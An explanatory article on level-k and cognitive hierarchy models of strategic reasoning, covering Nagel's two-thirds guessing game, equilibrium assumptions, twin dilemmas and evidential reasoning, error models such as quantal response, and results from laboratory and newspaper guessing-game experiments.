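# Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models: reasoning a few steps about other players

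## The problem of predicting a player who is predicting you

Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models are theories of how people choose when the result depends on what other people choose. They belong to behavioural game theory, the branch of economics that compares game theory's predictions with what players actually do. In both kinds of model, a player starts with a guess about how someone would act without thinking about the other players, reasons a few steps from there, and then stops. Economists developed these models from the mid-1990s on, largely because people facing an unfamiliar game often don't do what the standard theory predicts.

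A guessing game shows the problem. Everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100 at the same time, without talking. Whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a fixed prize, and players who tie split it. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, used this game with two thirds and other multipliers to study how people reason about each other.

A player who has no idea what the others will do might expect their numbers to be spread evenly across the range, which makes the average about 50 and the target about 33. (The player's own number also counts towards the average, so the exact target in a group of 15 is 32.6, but Nagel saw no sign that anyone works this out.) But the others can make the same calculation, and if they all pick 33, the target drops to 22. If they have thought of that as well, it drops to 15, and further steps of the same reasoning lower it to 10 and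 then 7. After *n* steps the number is 50 × (2/3)ⁿ, which falls below 1 at the tenth step and never reaches 0.

Nothing in this reasoning determines where the player should stop, because any reason to take one more step is also a reason for the others to take it. Taking too many steps is as bad as taking too few. If the rest of the group averages 33, a guess of 22 does very well and a guess of 2 very probably loses.

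John Maynard Keynes described a similar puzzle in 1936, in a passage that *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) quotes at length. He compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the average preference. A sensible competitor ignores their own taste and picks the faces they expect the others to pick, knowing that the others are doing the same. Nagel points out that the target in Keynes's contest is the average itself, so an observer can't tell from a choice how many steps of reasoning produced it. Making the target two thirds of the average solves this, because each step then leads to a different number.

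### What equilibrium assumes about beliefs

Game theory's standard answer to the guessing game is 0. Getting there takes a few definitions.

A *best response* is the action with the highest expected payoff, given a belief about what the others do. If a player gives probability $p(b)$ to the others doing $b$, and gets payoff $u(a,b)$ from doing $a$ when they do, then $a$ is a best response when no other action has a larger value of

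$$\sum_b p(b)\,u(a,b).$$

The belief itself can be badly wrong. The definition only requires that the action fit it.

An action is *strictly dominated* if some alternative gives a higher payoff whatever the others do. It is *weakly dominated* if some alternative never gives a lower payoff and sometimes gives a higher one. In the guessing game the average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 66.7, and every number above that is weakly dominated. A player can rule out those numbers without knowing anything about the others. A player who also believes the others are rational will expect them to rule out the same numbers, which lowers the highest possible target to 44.4. If the player also believes that the others believe everyone else is rational, it falls to 29.6.

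Each round of crossing out requires one more layer of belief about other people's rationality. To carry on forever, the players need *common knowledge* of rationality: everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Only 0 then survives. The previous argument started from 50, which is a guess about how an unthinking player behaves, whereas this one starts from 100 and needs no such guess.

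An *equilibrium* (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. The only equilibrium in this game is for everyone to choose 0. To prove this, Nagel supposes there is an equilibrium in which someone picks a positive number. Two thirds of the average must then be lower than the highest number picked, so anyone who picked that number would have a better chance with a lower one.

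Crawford and colleagues suggest reading equilibrium as an "equilibrium in beliefs", in which the players are rational and their beliefs about each other's strategies are correct. Correct beliefs are the more demanding requirement. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) starts from the observation that if each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, then the choices form an equilibrium, which nearly restates the definition. Its main results cover players who are unsure of each other's actions. With two players, it is enough that both know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know what each expects of the other. These facts need not be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. With three or more players, their beliefs must also come from a shared prior,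 and their expectations about each other must be common knowledge.

Rationality alone doesn't guarantee that players reach an equilibrium. Suppose two people get 2 each if both choose left, 1 each if both choose right, and nothing if their choices differ. Ann is certain that Bob will choose right, so she chooses right. Bob is certain that Ann will choose left, so he chooses left. Each has made the best response to their own belief, but both get nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) uses essentially this case to show that rational players can miss equilibrium when they are mistaken about each other. It also raises the question of how people who choose simultaneously would come to have correct beliefs about each other's choices.

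Experience is the usual explanation for how players come to predict each other correctly. According to Crawford and colleagues, people who have played enough similar games tend strongly to converge on equilibrium. They can get there by watching what others do and adjusting, without having to reason it out. Players have no such experience the first time they play an unfamiliar game, so their beliefs can be correct only through reasoning or luck. This makes first plays the hardest test of equilibrium as an account of how people think.

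The guessing game is, if anything, a lenient test of equilibrium play. Players can reach 0 by repeatedly crossing out numbers, which requires them to know that the others are rational, that the others know this too, and so on for enough steps, but doesn't require them to know each other's beliefs. Even so, nobody in Nagel's two-thirds sessions chose 0 in the first round. Choosing 0 would not have been clever, because the others chose numbers well above 0, which put the target well above 0 too. A player can therefore understand the game perfectly and still have good reason not to play its equilibrium.

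### A dilemma between agents with no contact

In the guessing game, what the other players think is a fact for the player to discover, like tomorrow's weather. It is less clear that a player can treat another player's choice this way when the two are very similar.

Consider a dilemma in which two players each either take 1 for themselves or give the other 3. Each cares only about their own total. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, who works on cooperation between AI systems, describes the game in this form in an interview with Filan, in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. The payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first:

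| | Other gives | Other takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Give** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Take** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Taking pays 1 more than giving whatever the other player does, so giving is strictly dominated, and the only equilibrium is for both to take. They end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by both giving. A player can see that taking is better without predicting what the other will do. There is therefore no regress, and players take whether they think one step ahead or ten.

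Suppose two players are isolated from each other but are psychological twins: they think alike, and both know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses such a pair to distinguish causal from evidential reasoning. A player who reasons causally treats the other's choice as fixed, because nothing the player does can affect it, while one who reasons evidentially treats their own choice as evidence about what the other will do.

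The arithmetic makes the disagreement precise. Let $r$ be the probability that the other gives. For a causal reasoner this number is the same whichever action the player considers, so giving is worth $3r$ and taking is worth $3r + 1$. Taking wins for every $r$. An evidential reasoner uses two numbers: $p$, the probability that the other gives if this player gives, and $q$, the probability that the other gives if this player takes. Giving is then worth $3p$ and taking is worth $3q + 1$, so giving is better whenever

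$$p - q > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

For perfect twins, $p$ is 1 and $q$ is 0, and giving beats taking by 3 to 1. For imperfect twins with $p$ at 0.7 and $q$ at 0.3, giving still beats taking, by 2.1 to 1.9.

The proof that no belief can justify a strictly dominated action assumes that players believe the others' choices don't depend on their own. Evidential reasoning drops that assumption, so it doesn't contradict the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on game theory uses the same four payoffs to show that giving may be rational for Ann if she believes that Bob can see her choice and will match it. Isolated twins are a harder case, because neither can see the other's choice and any matching comes from their similarity.

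Philosophers have argued about the same conflict since 1969 through Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only a closed box, or take it along with a second box that visibly holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. Whatever is already inside, taking both boxes yields a thousand more than taking one, but agents who take one box tend to leave with a million. The entry on causal decision theory defends taking both, on the grounds that a good decision should bring about a good outcome and not merely be a sign of one. Causal theorists answer the complaint that one-boxers end up richer by saying that the set-up rewards irrationality. The dispute is still open. In the dilemma, the two kinds of reasoning lead to different choices as soon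 as $p - q$ exceeds a third.

It is hard to say whether any two people are that similar. Oesterheld gives the example of brothers, who share genes and an upbringing but may or may not decide alike. He notes that the situation is ordinary for computer programs, because two copies of the same language model can interact.

*Acausal coordination* is coordination between agents who can't communicate with or affect each other and rely only on predicting each other. An entry on the discussion site LessWrong describes a version called acausal trade, in which each agent does what the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same. Reputation, retaliation and outside enforcement play no part. The idea grew out of Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality", which concerns players who reason alike. Acausal trade is supposed to work between dissimilar agents too, even if they can only estimate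 the chance that the other exists.

A natural objection is that an agent could let the other commit and then back out at the last moment. The LessWrong entry replies that a good enough predictor would have foreseen this too. That reply depends entirely on prediction, and the entry concedes that if one agent is set on taking and the other can foresee it, neither gives.

### How the predictions regress, and ways to stop them

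The problem from the guessing game also arises when agents try to predict each other. Suppose one agent will give only if it predicts that the other will give. The other's choice depends on what it predicts the first agent will do, which the first agent is still trying to decide. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) treats this loop as a central problem for artificial agents that learn alongside each other.

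If the agents are programs, the loop is literal. A program could run the other player's program, see what it does and respond, provided the other program halts. But if both try this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither produces an answer. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) illustrates the regress with Vizzini in *The Princess Bride*, who tries to work out which of two cups holds the poison from what his opponent will think he thinks.

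One way out of the regress is to find a *fixed point*, a pair of predictions that are both correct when each agent acts on its own prediction. Equilibrium is a fixed point of this kind. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) construct one for programs by giving them all access to an idealised oracle that answers queries about the outputs of programs with access to the same oracle. The oracle answers some queries at random, so a program can't make it wrong by querying its own output and then doing the opposite. Agents that use the oracle and reason causally play a Nash equilibrium, which in the dilemma means that both take. But removing the regress doesn't by itself determine what agents do. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe also reach consistent predictions, but they predict their own actions along with everything else and reason evidentially, so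 an agent facing its exact copy has grounds to cooperate.

There may also be more than one fixed point. Suppose each of two agents gives if it predicts that the other will give, and takes otherwise. Their predictions are correct if both give and also if both take, so consistency doesn't determine which outcome occurs.

Another way out is a *finite cut*. The agent supposes that somewhere down the chain there is a player who doesn't predict anyone, works out the best response to that player, then the best response to that, and stops after a few rounds. In the guessing game, this gives the sequence that starts at 50. The calculation always ends, and it is much easier than finding a fixed point, which Crawford and colleagues think people generally avoid when they meet a game for the first time. But the answer can depend on the assumed behaviour at the bottom and on the number of rounds. The agent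 also makes the awkward assumption that everyone else is less sophisticated, so none of them are *peers*, meaning players who reason at exactly the agent's own level. Crawford and colleagues warn that letting players consider that others may be peers brings the fixed-point problems back.

An agent can also use a *coarse model* of the other player instead of a full simulation. In the dilemma, an evidential reasoner needs only an estimate of $p - q$, and a rough one is enough if it is clearly above or below a third. Meulemans and colleagues mention earlier work that gives agents a single score for how similar they are, but consider one number a poor summary of similarity. Someone also has to supply the score, and an agent that tries to derive it by thinking through the other's reasoning may end up back in the loop of predicting a player who is predicting it.

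How well does assuming that people stop reasoning about each other after a finite number of steps describe what they do, and how well does it predict their behaviour in games they have not played before? If artificial agents that cannot communicate limit their reasoning about each other in the same way, can they still coordinate on giving, or does the limit itself lead them to take?

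## How level-k and cognitive hierarchy models work

Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models both end the regress of reasoning about other players after a finite number of steps, but they differ in how much reasoning a player expects from the others. In a level-k model, a player who reasons three steps expects everyone else to reason exactly two. In a cognitive hierarchy model, the same player expects a mixture of people who reason two steps, one step or not at all. This difference raises the player's guess in the two-thirds game from 14.8 to 23.9, and in some games it determines whether anyone reaches equilibrium.

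### Level-k

The starting point is *level-0*, or the anchor: the assumed behaviour of a player who does not think about others. Modellers usually assume that a level-0 player picks every action with equal probability. A *level-k player*, for any *k* from 1 up, best-responds to the belief that everyone else is level *k* − 1. If $\sigma_{k-1}(b)$ is the probability that a level *k* − 1 player chooses $b$, then a level-k player chooses

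$$a_k = \arg\max_a \sum_b \sigma_{k-1}(b)\,u(a,b).$$

The anchor fixes $\sigma_0$, which determines what level 1 does, which determines what level 2 does, and so on. If the players have different roles, each level responds to the level below it in the other role, so a level-2 buyer responds to a level-1 seller, who responds to a level-0 buyer.

The model has several originators. In *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players* (1994), Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson sorted people by how many steps they reasoned. In *On Players' Models of Other Players* (1995), they tested a theory with five boundedly rational types, which differ in how they model the other players and in how well they can find the best choice given that model. Nagel stated the version for guessing games, in which a level-0 player picks 50, either as the average of a random choice or because 50 stands out. In *Cognition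 and Behavior in Normal-Form Games* (2001), Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta hid the payoffs on a computer screen and recorded which ones people looked up, to study people's reasoning through their searches as well as their choices.

Level-0 players don't have to exist. Researchers who estimate the share of people at each level usually find few or none at level 0. Crawford and colleagues therefore treat level 0 as a description of what level-1 players assume about others. The behavior assigned to level 0 still matters a great deal, because every higher level's choice follows from it.

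### The cognitive hierarchy

A level-3 player has to work out what level-0 and level-1 players would do, yet in the level-k model this player is certain of never meeting one. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, drop this assumption. They first specify what share of the population reasons *k* steps, using the Poisson distribution:

$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!}.$$

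The model's single parameter, τ (tau), is the average number of steps. The share of players at level *k* is τ/*k* times the share at the level below, so the shares shrink quickly once *k* exceeds τ. Camerer and colleagues justify this pattern by the limits of working memory, since each further step requires all the earlier calculations plus a new one. They put τ at about 1.5, though later researchers have disputed that figure.

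A level-k player in the hierarchy knows the relative shares of the lower levels but overlooks everyone at level *k* or above. The player's belief that another player is level *h* is therefore

$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} f(l)} \quad \text{for } h < k,$$

and zero for every other level. The player then best-responds to the resulting mixture.

Take the two-thirds game with an anchor of 50 and τ = 1.5. A level-1 player believes that everyone is level 0 and guesses 33.3, as in the level-k model. Level 0 makes up 22.3% of the population and level 1 makes up 33.5%, so a level-2 player believes that 40% of the others are level 0 and 60% are level 1. The average this player expects is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and two thirds of that is 26.7. A level-3 player gives the three lower levels weights of 28%, 41% and 31%, expects an average of 35.9 and guesses 23.9. (These figures ignore the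 effect of the player's own number and assume that players aim at two thirds of the average they expect.)

| Level | Share of players at τ = 1.5 | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 22.3% | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 33.5% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25.1% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 12.6% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 4.7% | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| 5 | 1.4% | 6.6 | 22.5 |

The level-k guesses shrink by a third at each level and approach 0, while the cognitive hierarchy guesses flatten out at about 22.3. This is partly because players at every higher level still believe that some players are level 0, which raises the average they expect. Also, beyond level 1, each level makes up a smaller share of the population than the one below it, so including it changes the belief less and less. A level-5 player and a level-6 player believe almost the same thing, and neither gains much from thinking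 further.

The flattening also means that high-level players in the cognitive hierarchy model guess correctly. If the population matches the table, the average guess is 33.5 and the target is 22.3, which is what the highest levels guess. If the same population follows the level-k rule, the average is 30.3 and the target is 20.2. Level 2 comes closest with 22.2, and each higher level guesses further below the target. Camerer and colleagues object to the level-k belief because it moves further from the true distribution as players think harder, but they report that the level-k model fits the data about as well as their own.

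### How errors enter

So far we have assumed that every player above level 0 always finds the best response, which is often unrealistic. When only two people play the two-thirds game, the lower number always wins, so 0 is the best choice whatever the other player does. The model therefore predicts that everyone at level 1 or above will choose 0, which is 78% of players when τ = 1.5. Camerer and colleagues found that more players chose 0 in two-player groups than in three-player groups, but still far fewer than 78%.

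The usual repair is *logit choice*, which makes better actions more likely without making them certain. If action $a$ has expected payoff $U(a)$, the player chooses it with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda U(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda U(a')}}.$$

The parameter λ (lambda) measures how strongly the player responds to payoffs. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches a best response. In the dilemma where each player takes 1 or gives the other 3, taking always earns the player 1 more than giving, so the probability of taking is $e^\lambda/(1+e^\lambda)$ whatever the player believes about the other's choice. This probability is 73% at λ = 1 and 95% at λ = 3.

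*Quantal level-k* models replace the best response with logit choice at every level from 1 up. The modeller must decide whether players know that others make mistakes. In most level-k applications they don't, so a level-2 player responds to what level 1 would do without errors, and errors affect only the player's own choice. Some models let a level-2 player anticipate level 1's mistakes, which makes the player's calculation harder.

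*Quantal response equilibrium*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995, has no levels of reasoning. All players make logit errors and have correct beliefs about how often the others make them. The model thus relaxes the assumption that players best-respond, whereas the cognitive hierarchy model keeps that assumption and allows beliefs to be wrong. Finding the equilibrium requires solving for a fixed point.

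Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, connect the two. Players in their *truncated quantal response equilibrium* differ in λ, and each overlooks everyone whose λ is above some threshold. In one version λ rises in equal steps, so that a level-k player has λ = γ*k* and recognises only the lower levels. Players at higher levels therefore also make fewer mistakes. In the dilemma with γ = 1, level-0 players give half the time, level-1 players 27% of the time, level-2 players 12% and level-3 players 5%. As γ grows, the errors above level 0 disappear and, in almost all games, the model's predictions converge on those of the cognitive hierarchy. In that limit only level-0 players give, so level 0 serves as the hierarchy's error term. At τ = 1.5, their giving makes up 11% of all choices.

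Players may also make more mistakes the deeper they reason. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021) models this with two parameters. The precision at depth *k* is βγᵏ, where β is the player's overall capacity and γ, here a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly precision falls with depth. With β = 4 and γ = 0.5, precision falls from 4 to 2 to 1 to 0.5, and keeps halving until the player relies on a prior guess. With unlimited β and γ = 1, the model reduces to equilibrium play.

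Experiments can help distinguish models based on errors from models based on levels of reasoning. Rogers and colleagues had people play a version of matching pennies in which each player saw one of their two actions listed twice. Logit choice gives every listed copy its own share of probability, so quantal response equilibrium predicts that players will choose the duplicated action too often. It predicted that the row player would choose the unduplicated action 51% of the time, while the cognitive hierarchy model predicted 73%. The observed rate was 78%.

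### When the levels reach equilibrium and when they cycle

In some games a level-k player arrives at equilibrium after a few steps, even from a strange anchor. Liu and Ziegler (2025), in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, use the following game, with the row player's payoffs first:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Up** | 3, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Middle** | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 0 |
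| **Down** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 0 |

Right is strictly dominated for the column player. Once Right is gone, Middle dominates Down. Once Down is gone, Left dominates Centre, and then Up dominates Middle. Four rounds of elimination leave only Up and Left.

Suppose that level-0 players choose Down and Right, two actions that don't survive repeated elimination of strictly dominated actions. At level 1, the row player's best response to Right is Down, and the column player's best response to Down is Centre. Level-2 players choose Middle and Centre, level-3 players choose Middle and Left, and players at level 4 and above choose Up and Left. In a two-player game, a level-k player's action always survives *k* rounds of elimination. If four rounds solve the game, everyone from level 4 up therefore plays the equilibrium, and the choice of level-0 actions affects only the levels below.

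The cognitive hierarchy gives no such guarantee. With the same anchor and τ = 1.5, the row player chooses Middle and the column player chooses Centre at every level from 2 up. Left is worth choosing only if the row player is less than 50% likely to choose Down. But level-0 and level-1 row players all choose Down, and they make up 56% of the population, so a column player at any level puts the chance of Down at 56% or more and keeps choosing Centre. This is a sensible choice if the population really has that mix. A higher τ can change the outcome because it puts fewer players at levels 0 and 1. Camerer and colleagues show that as τ grows without limit, the hierarchy converges to any equilibrium that players can reach by finitely many rounds of eliminating weakly dominated actions, though it does not converge to an equilibrium in every game.

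In a cognitive hierarchy model, once a level-k player chooses an action that is an equilibrium when everyone chooses it, all higher levels choose it too. The next level believes it faces the same mix of lower-level players that level k did, plus some level-k players. The action is a best response to the original mix, because level k chose it, and to the level-k players, because it is an equilibrium. It is therefore a best response to the two combined.

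Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models can predict which of several equilibria players will favor, which consistency of beliefs alone can't do. Camerer and colleagues consider a game in which players earn 1 each if all of them choose High. A player who chooses Low gets a sure amount *x* between 0 and 1, and a player who chooses High gets nothing if anyone else chooses Low. All High and all Low are both equilibria. With two players, a level-1 player expects the other to choose High half the time, and so chooses High if *x* is below 0.5. With three players, a level-1 player expects both of the others to choose High only a quarter of the time, and so chooses High only if *x* is below 0.25. Higher-level players make the same choice as level-1 players. For *x* = 0.4, the model predicts mostly High in pairs and mostly Low in groups of three.

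In other games, the predicted choice keeps changing as the level rises. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the matcher wins if the coins match while the other player wins if they differ. Suppose level-0 players lean towards heads. The matcher then plays heads at level 1, tails at levels 2 and 3, and heads at levels 4 and 5, in a pattern that repeats every four levels. The other player goes through the same cycle one level out of step. In equilibrium both players choose heads or tails with equal chances, but no single level above 0 does this, so only a population spread over several levels can come close to an even split.

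A market-entry game shows why Camerer and colleagues prefer a mixture. The market has room for a fraction *d* of the players. Entering pays 1 if there is room for everyone who enters and 0 if there isn't, while staying out pays 0.5. Half of the level-0 players enter, so a level-1 player enters if *d* is above 0.5. In the level-k model, a level-2 player expects everyone else to do the same, and so enters only if *d* is below 0.5. A level-3 player chooses as level 1 does. Averaging these choices makes entry jump at *d* = 0.5 and stay flat elsewhere, whereas entry in experiments rises steadily with *d*. In the hierarchy with τ = 1.5, a level-2 player enters when *d* is between 0.2 and 0.5 or above 0.8, which fills some of the gaps left by lower levels. The fit isn't perfect, because for any τ above about 1.25 the model predicts a small dip in entry just above *d* = 0.5.

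Cycling is a serious problem for these models when people play the equilibrium. Rogers and colleagues adapted a three-action game from Stahl and Wilson in which level 1 chooses B, level 2 chooses A, level 3 chooses B again, and the levels never reach the equilibrium action, C. In their experiment, 63% of choices were C. The cognitive hierarchy model fit best with τ = 0, which assumes that everyone chooses at random, while quantal response equilibrium predicted that 64% of choices would be C.

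### Allowing for peers

Neither model lets players consider that others may reason as many steps as they do. Camerer and colleagues defend this restriction with evidence that people are overconfident about their relative skill. They also report that removing it gave a worse fit in five data sets.

Koriyama and Ozkes (2020), in *Inclusive Cognitive Hierarchy*, let peers back in. A level-k player's belief now includes level *k* itself:

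$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k} f(l)} \quad \text{for } h \le k.$$

The player's best response now depends on what peers do, which is the same best response, so each level has its own fixed point. In the two-thirds game with τ = 1.5, a level-1 player believes that 40% of the others are level 0 and 60% are peers. If level-1 players guess *x*, then

$$x = \tfrac{2}{3}(0.4 \times 50 + 0.6x),$$

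which gives 22.2. Level 2 then guesses 19.3 and level 3 guesses 18.4. All of these are lower than the ordinary hierarchy's guesses, but they flatten out in the same way, at about 18. A player who believed that everyone was a peer would need *x* = ⅔*x*, and the only solution is 0, the equilibrium.

Peers, meaning other players at the same level, matter much more in games where a player's best response overcorrects for what the others do. Suppose eleven players each choose any number, positive or negative, and each loses the square of the total. The best response is to cancel out the sum of the other ten choices. If level-0 players choose 1 on average, level-k players choose −10, 100 and −1,000 at levels 1, 2 and 3. Choices in the cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5 also swing widely, from −10 at level 1 to 56 at level 2. A level-1 player who allows for peers realises that those peers will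 be correcting too and chooses −0.57, and a level-2 player who does so chooses −0.10. Koriyama and Ozkes prove that this contrast holds for a whole class of games in which the best response to the average gets steeper without limit as the group grows. As it does, level-k and hierarchy players move ever further from equilibrium, while players at level 2 and above who allow for peers converge on it.

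The evidence for peers in the guessing game is weaker. Koriyama and Ozkes fitted all three models to the average guess in seven samples, then compared the spread of guesses each model predicted with the actual spread. In the largest sample, 7,893 newspaper readers, the standard deviation was 20.2. The model with peers predicted 14.3, level-k 12.1 and the ordinary hierarchy 7.7. The model with peers came closest in every sample, but all three models predicted too little variation.

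Players might also believe that someone else reasons more steps ahead than they do, a belief that even the inclusive hierarchy rules out. *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?* (Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland, 2025) proposes a way to identify such players from their choices and tries it in an experiment.

### What a player must believe

Someone who guesses 22 in the two-thirds game may be unable to think any further, or may have worked out the whole sequence down to 0 and decided that the others will guess 33. The original models don't distinguish between these explanations.

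Liu and Ziegler separate a player's level, *k*, from the number of steps the player reasons, *n*. The level describes only what the player believes. A player of level *k* is certain that the opponent is level *k* − 1, and anyone who thinks they are facing level 0 expects the anchor. Liu and Ziegler also assume that players are rational, and that everyone believes all of this, believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. No player's ability to reason is limited. If two level-2 players meet, each wrongly believes the other is level 1, but both are rational.

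They prove that when *n* is at least *k*, the player does exactly what the level-k model predicts. A level-2 row player in the three-by-three game chooses Middle after two steps of reasoning and would still choose Middle after a hundred, because more thinking doesn't change the belief that the opponent is level 1. When *n* is smaller than *k*, the player's limited ability to reason leaves the choice open, and the only conclusion is that the action survives *n* rounds of elimination. A level-4 row player who stops after two steps has ruled out Down but has no grounds for choosing between Up and Middle.

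Crawford and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive but think that people stop reasoning early mainly because they expect others to stop. If that is right, players should reason further when they meet a cleverer opponent, whereas they shouldn't if they stop because of limited ability.

Liu and Ziegler also show that if players believe only that their opponent is at some lower level, and an observer doesn't know the anchor, any action that isn't strictly dominated is possible. So the assumption that people reason a few steps predicts almost nothing by itself. The sharp predictions come from specifying the anchor and players' exact beliefs about who is at which level.

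Another line of theory limits what players can form beliefs about. For example, a player might have a view of what an opponent believes about the economy, but no view of what the opponent thinks others believe. Kets (2014), in *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information*, shows that the standard model of beliefs, which assumes players reason to infinite depth, can't in general reproduce the equilibrium behaviour of such players.

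### What the modeller has to choose

The choice of anchor matters most, and researchers disagree about what it should be in games where some actions stand out. Even in the guessing game, it affects how a guess is interpreted. With a multiplier of two thirds, a guess of 30 is a little more than one step from an anchor of 50, but almost exactly three steps from 100, the top of the range. Nagel used this multiplier partly to tell these starting points apart. With a multiplier of one half, a sequence starting at 100 reaches 50 after one step, then continues through 25 and 12.5, just as a sequence starting at 50 does.

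Uniform random choice by level-0 players is a popular anchor partly because it gives every action some chance of being chosen. Researchers usually estimate the hierarchy by finding the τ that makes the observed choices most probable, and a single choice with zero probability under the model would reduce the probability of the whole data set to zero.

Changing the share of players at each level changes how many people make each guess in a level-k model, but in a cognitive hierarchy model it also changes the guesses themselves, because players' beliefs depend on the shares. Camerer and colleagues compared a Poisson distribution of levels with a version that estimates the share at each level separately, up to level 7. Estimating the shares separately improved the fit by less than 1% in four of five data sets. Crawford and colleagues accept that the Poisson distribution does little harm in some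 applications but find it too restrictive in others.

The error structure is the easiest of these choices to abuse. Crawford and colleagues cite a proof by Philip Haile and coauthors that quantal response equilibrium can match any data set with one observation for each player in each game, if the modeller can choose any distribution of errors. Requiring better actions to be more likely than worse ones restores some of the model's ability to make predictions, but most researchers go further and use the logit form, largely because it is customary and tends to fit.

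## Experiments with guessing and money-request games

A guess of 22 in the two-thirds game fits level 2, but people can arrive at it in other ways. One person might sense that the others will average about 33 and take a single step of reasoning from there. Another might rule out every number above 66.7, treat the remaining numbers as equally likely, and take two thirds of their average, which gives 22.2. A level-5 player in the cognitive hierarchy model also guesses about 22, and some people pick it on a hunch. A single guess is therefore weak evidence of how someone reasoned. In better experiments, different ways of reasoning lead to different choices.

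### Nagel's sessions

Nagel ran ten sessions of the guessing game, each with 15 to 18 people seated far apart. The multiplier was one half in three sessions, two thirds in four and four thirds in three, and nobody could join more than one session. The winner of each round got 20 Deutschmarks, about $13. Each group played four rounds, and after every round the players saw all the numbers, the average and the target on the blackboard, so only the first round shows how people reason when they know nothing about the others' play.

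Changing the multiplier helps to separate reasoning from hunches. People who pick a favourite number should pick it whatever the multiplier is, while people who reason from 50 should move to new numbers. First-round guesses did move:

| Multiplier | One step from 50 | Two steps from 50 | Average first guess | Resulting target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 25 | 12.5 | 27.1 | 13.5 |
| 2/3 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 36.7 | 24.5 |
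| 4/3 | 66.7 | 88.9 | 60.1 | 80.2 |

To test whether the guesses clustered, Nagel drew a band around each predicted number, such as 30–37 for one step and 20–25 for two steps in the two-thirds game. With multipliers of one half and two thirds, nearly half of all guesses fell in the bands for one or two steps, and few fell between those bands. For all three multipliers, the bands contained significantly more guesses than they would if guesses were spread randomly. Only 6% to 10% of guesses were at three steps or beyond. Assuming that players start reasoning from 100 instead of 50 explains the data less well. With a multiplier of four thirds, that assumption predicts only guesses of 100, and with two thirds it predicts clusters at 66.7, 44.4 and 29.6, which Nagel didn't find.

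This is good evidence that many people in the group reasoned from about 50, but it doesn't show which ones did. About a quarter of the guesses in the two-thirds sessions fell in the two-step band, which also contained the best possible guess, 24.5. So a player who had an accurate sense of what the others would do, without any theory, would have looked like a level-2 player.

Guesses moved towards equilibrium as players repeated the game. In one of the two-thirds sessions, the average fell from 37.7 to 20.2, then to 10.0 and 3.2. By the fourth round of the one-half sessions, more than half of the guesses were below 1, although only three of the 48 players chose 0. With a multiplier of four thirds, the guesses rose, and 68% of players ended at 100, which is an equilibrium of that game.

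Nagel found no sign that players learned to reason more deeply over the rounds. After the first round, the previous average is a better starting point than 50. Two steps from an average of 37.7 is 16.8, and two steps from 20.2 is 9.0, so a player can keep taking two steps and still guess lower every time. Measured this way, two steps remained the most common depth in the two-thirds sessions, at 31%, 46% and 48% of guesses in rounds two to four. But the guesses no longer clustered around the predicted numbers, and Nagel preferred an explanation in which players don't reason about other people. Players who had guessed too high relative to the previous average guessed lower relative to the next one, and players who had guessed too low went higher. This rule correctly predicted the direction of 73% of adjustments by players who had just won nothing.

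### Newspaper readers and game theorists

Nagel's players were students who had a few minutes to think and played for a small prize. In 1997 the *Financial Times*, the Spanish business daily *Expansión* and the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* each invited its readers to play the two-thirds game. Readers had one to two weeks to decide, and about 7,900 people sent in numbers. Two of the contests offered prizes worth $600 to $800, and the third offered a pair of transatlantic plane tickets. Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (1999) compared the three contests with each other and with smaller experiments in *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*.

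The average guess was 18.9 in the *Financial Times*, where 13 won; 25.5 in *Expansión*, where 16.99 won; and 22.1 in *Spektrum*, where 14.7 won. In all three contests the most popular choices were 33, 22 and the equilibrium, which was 0 or 1 depending on the rules. The organisers had much less control than in a laboratory. The *Financial Times* illustrated the rules with an example in which 20 won, which may have lowered guesses, and some readers tried to get their friends to send in 100 so that a higher number would win.

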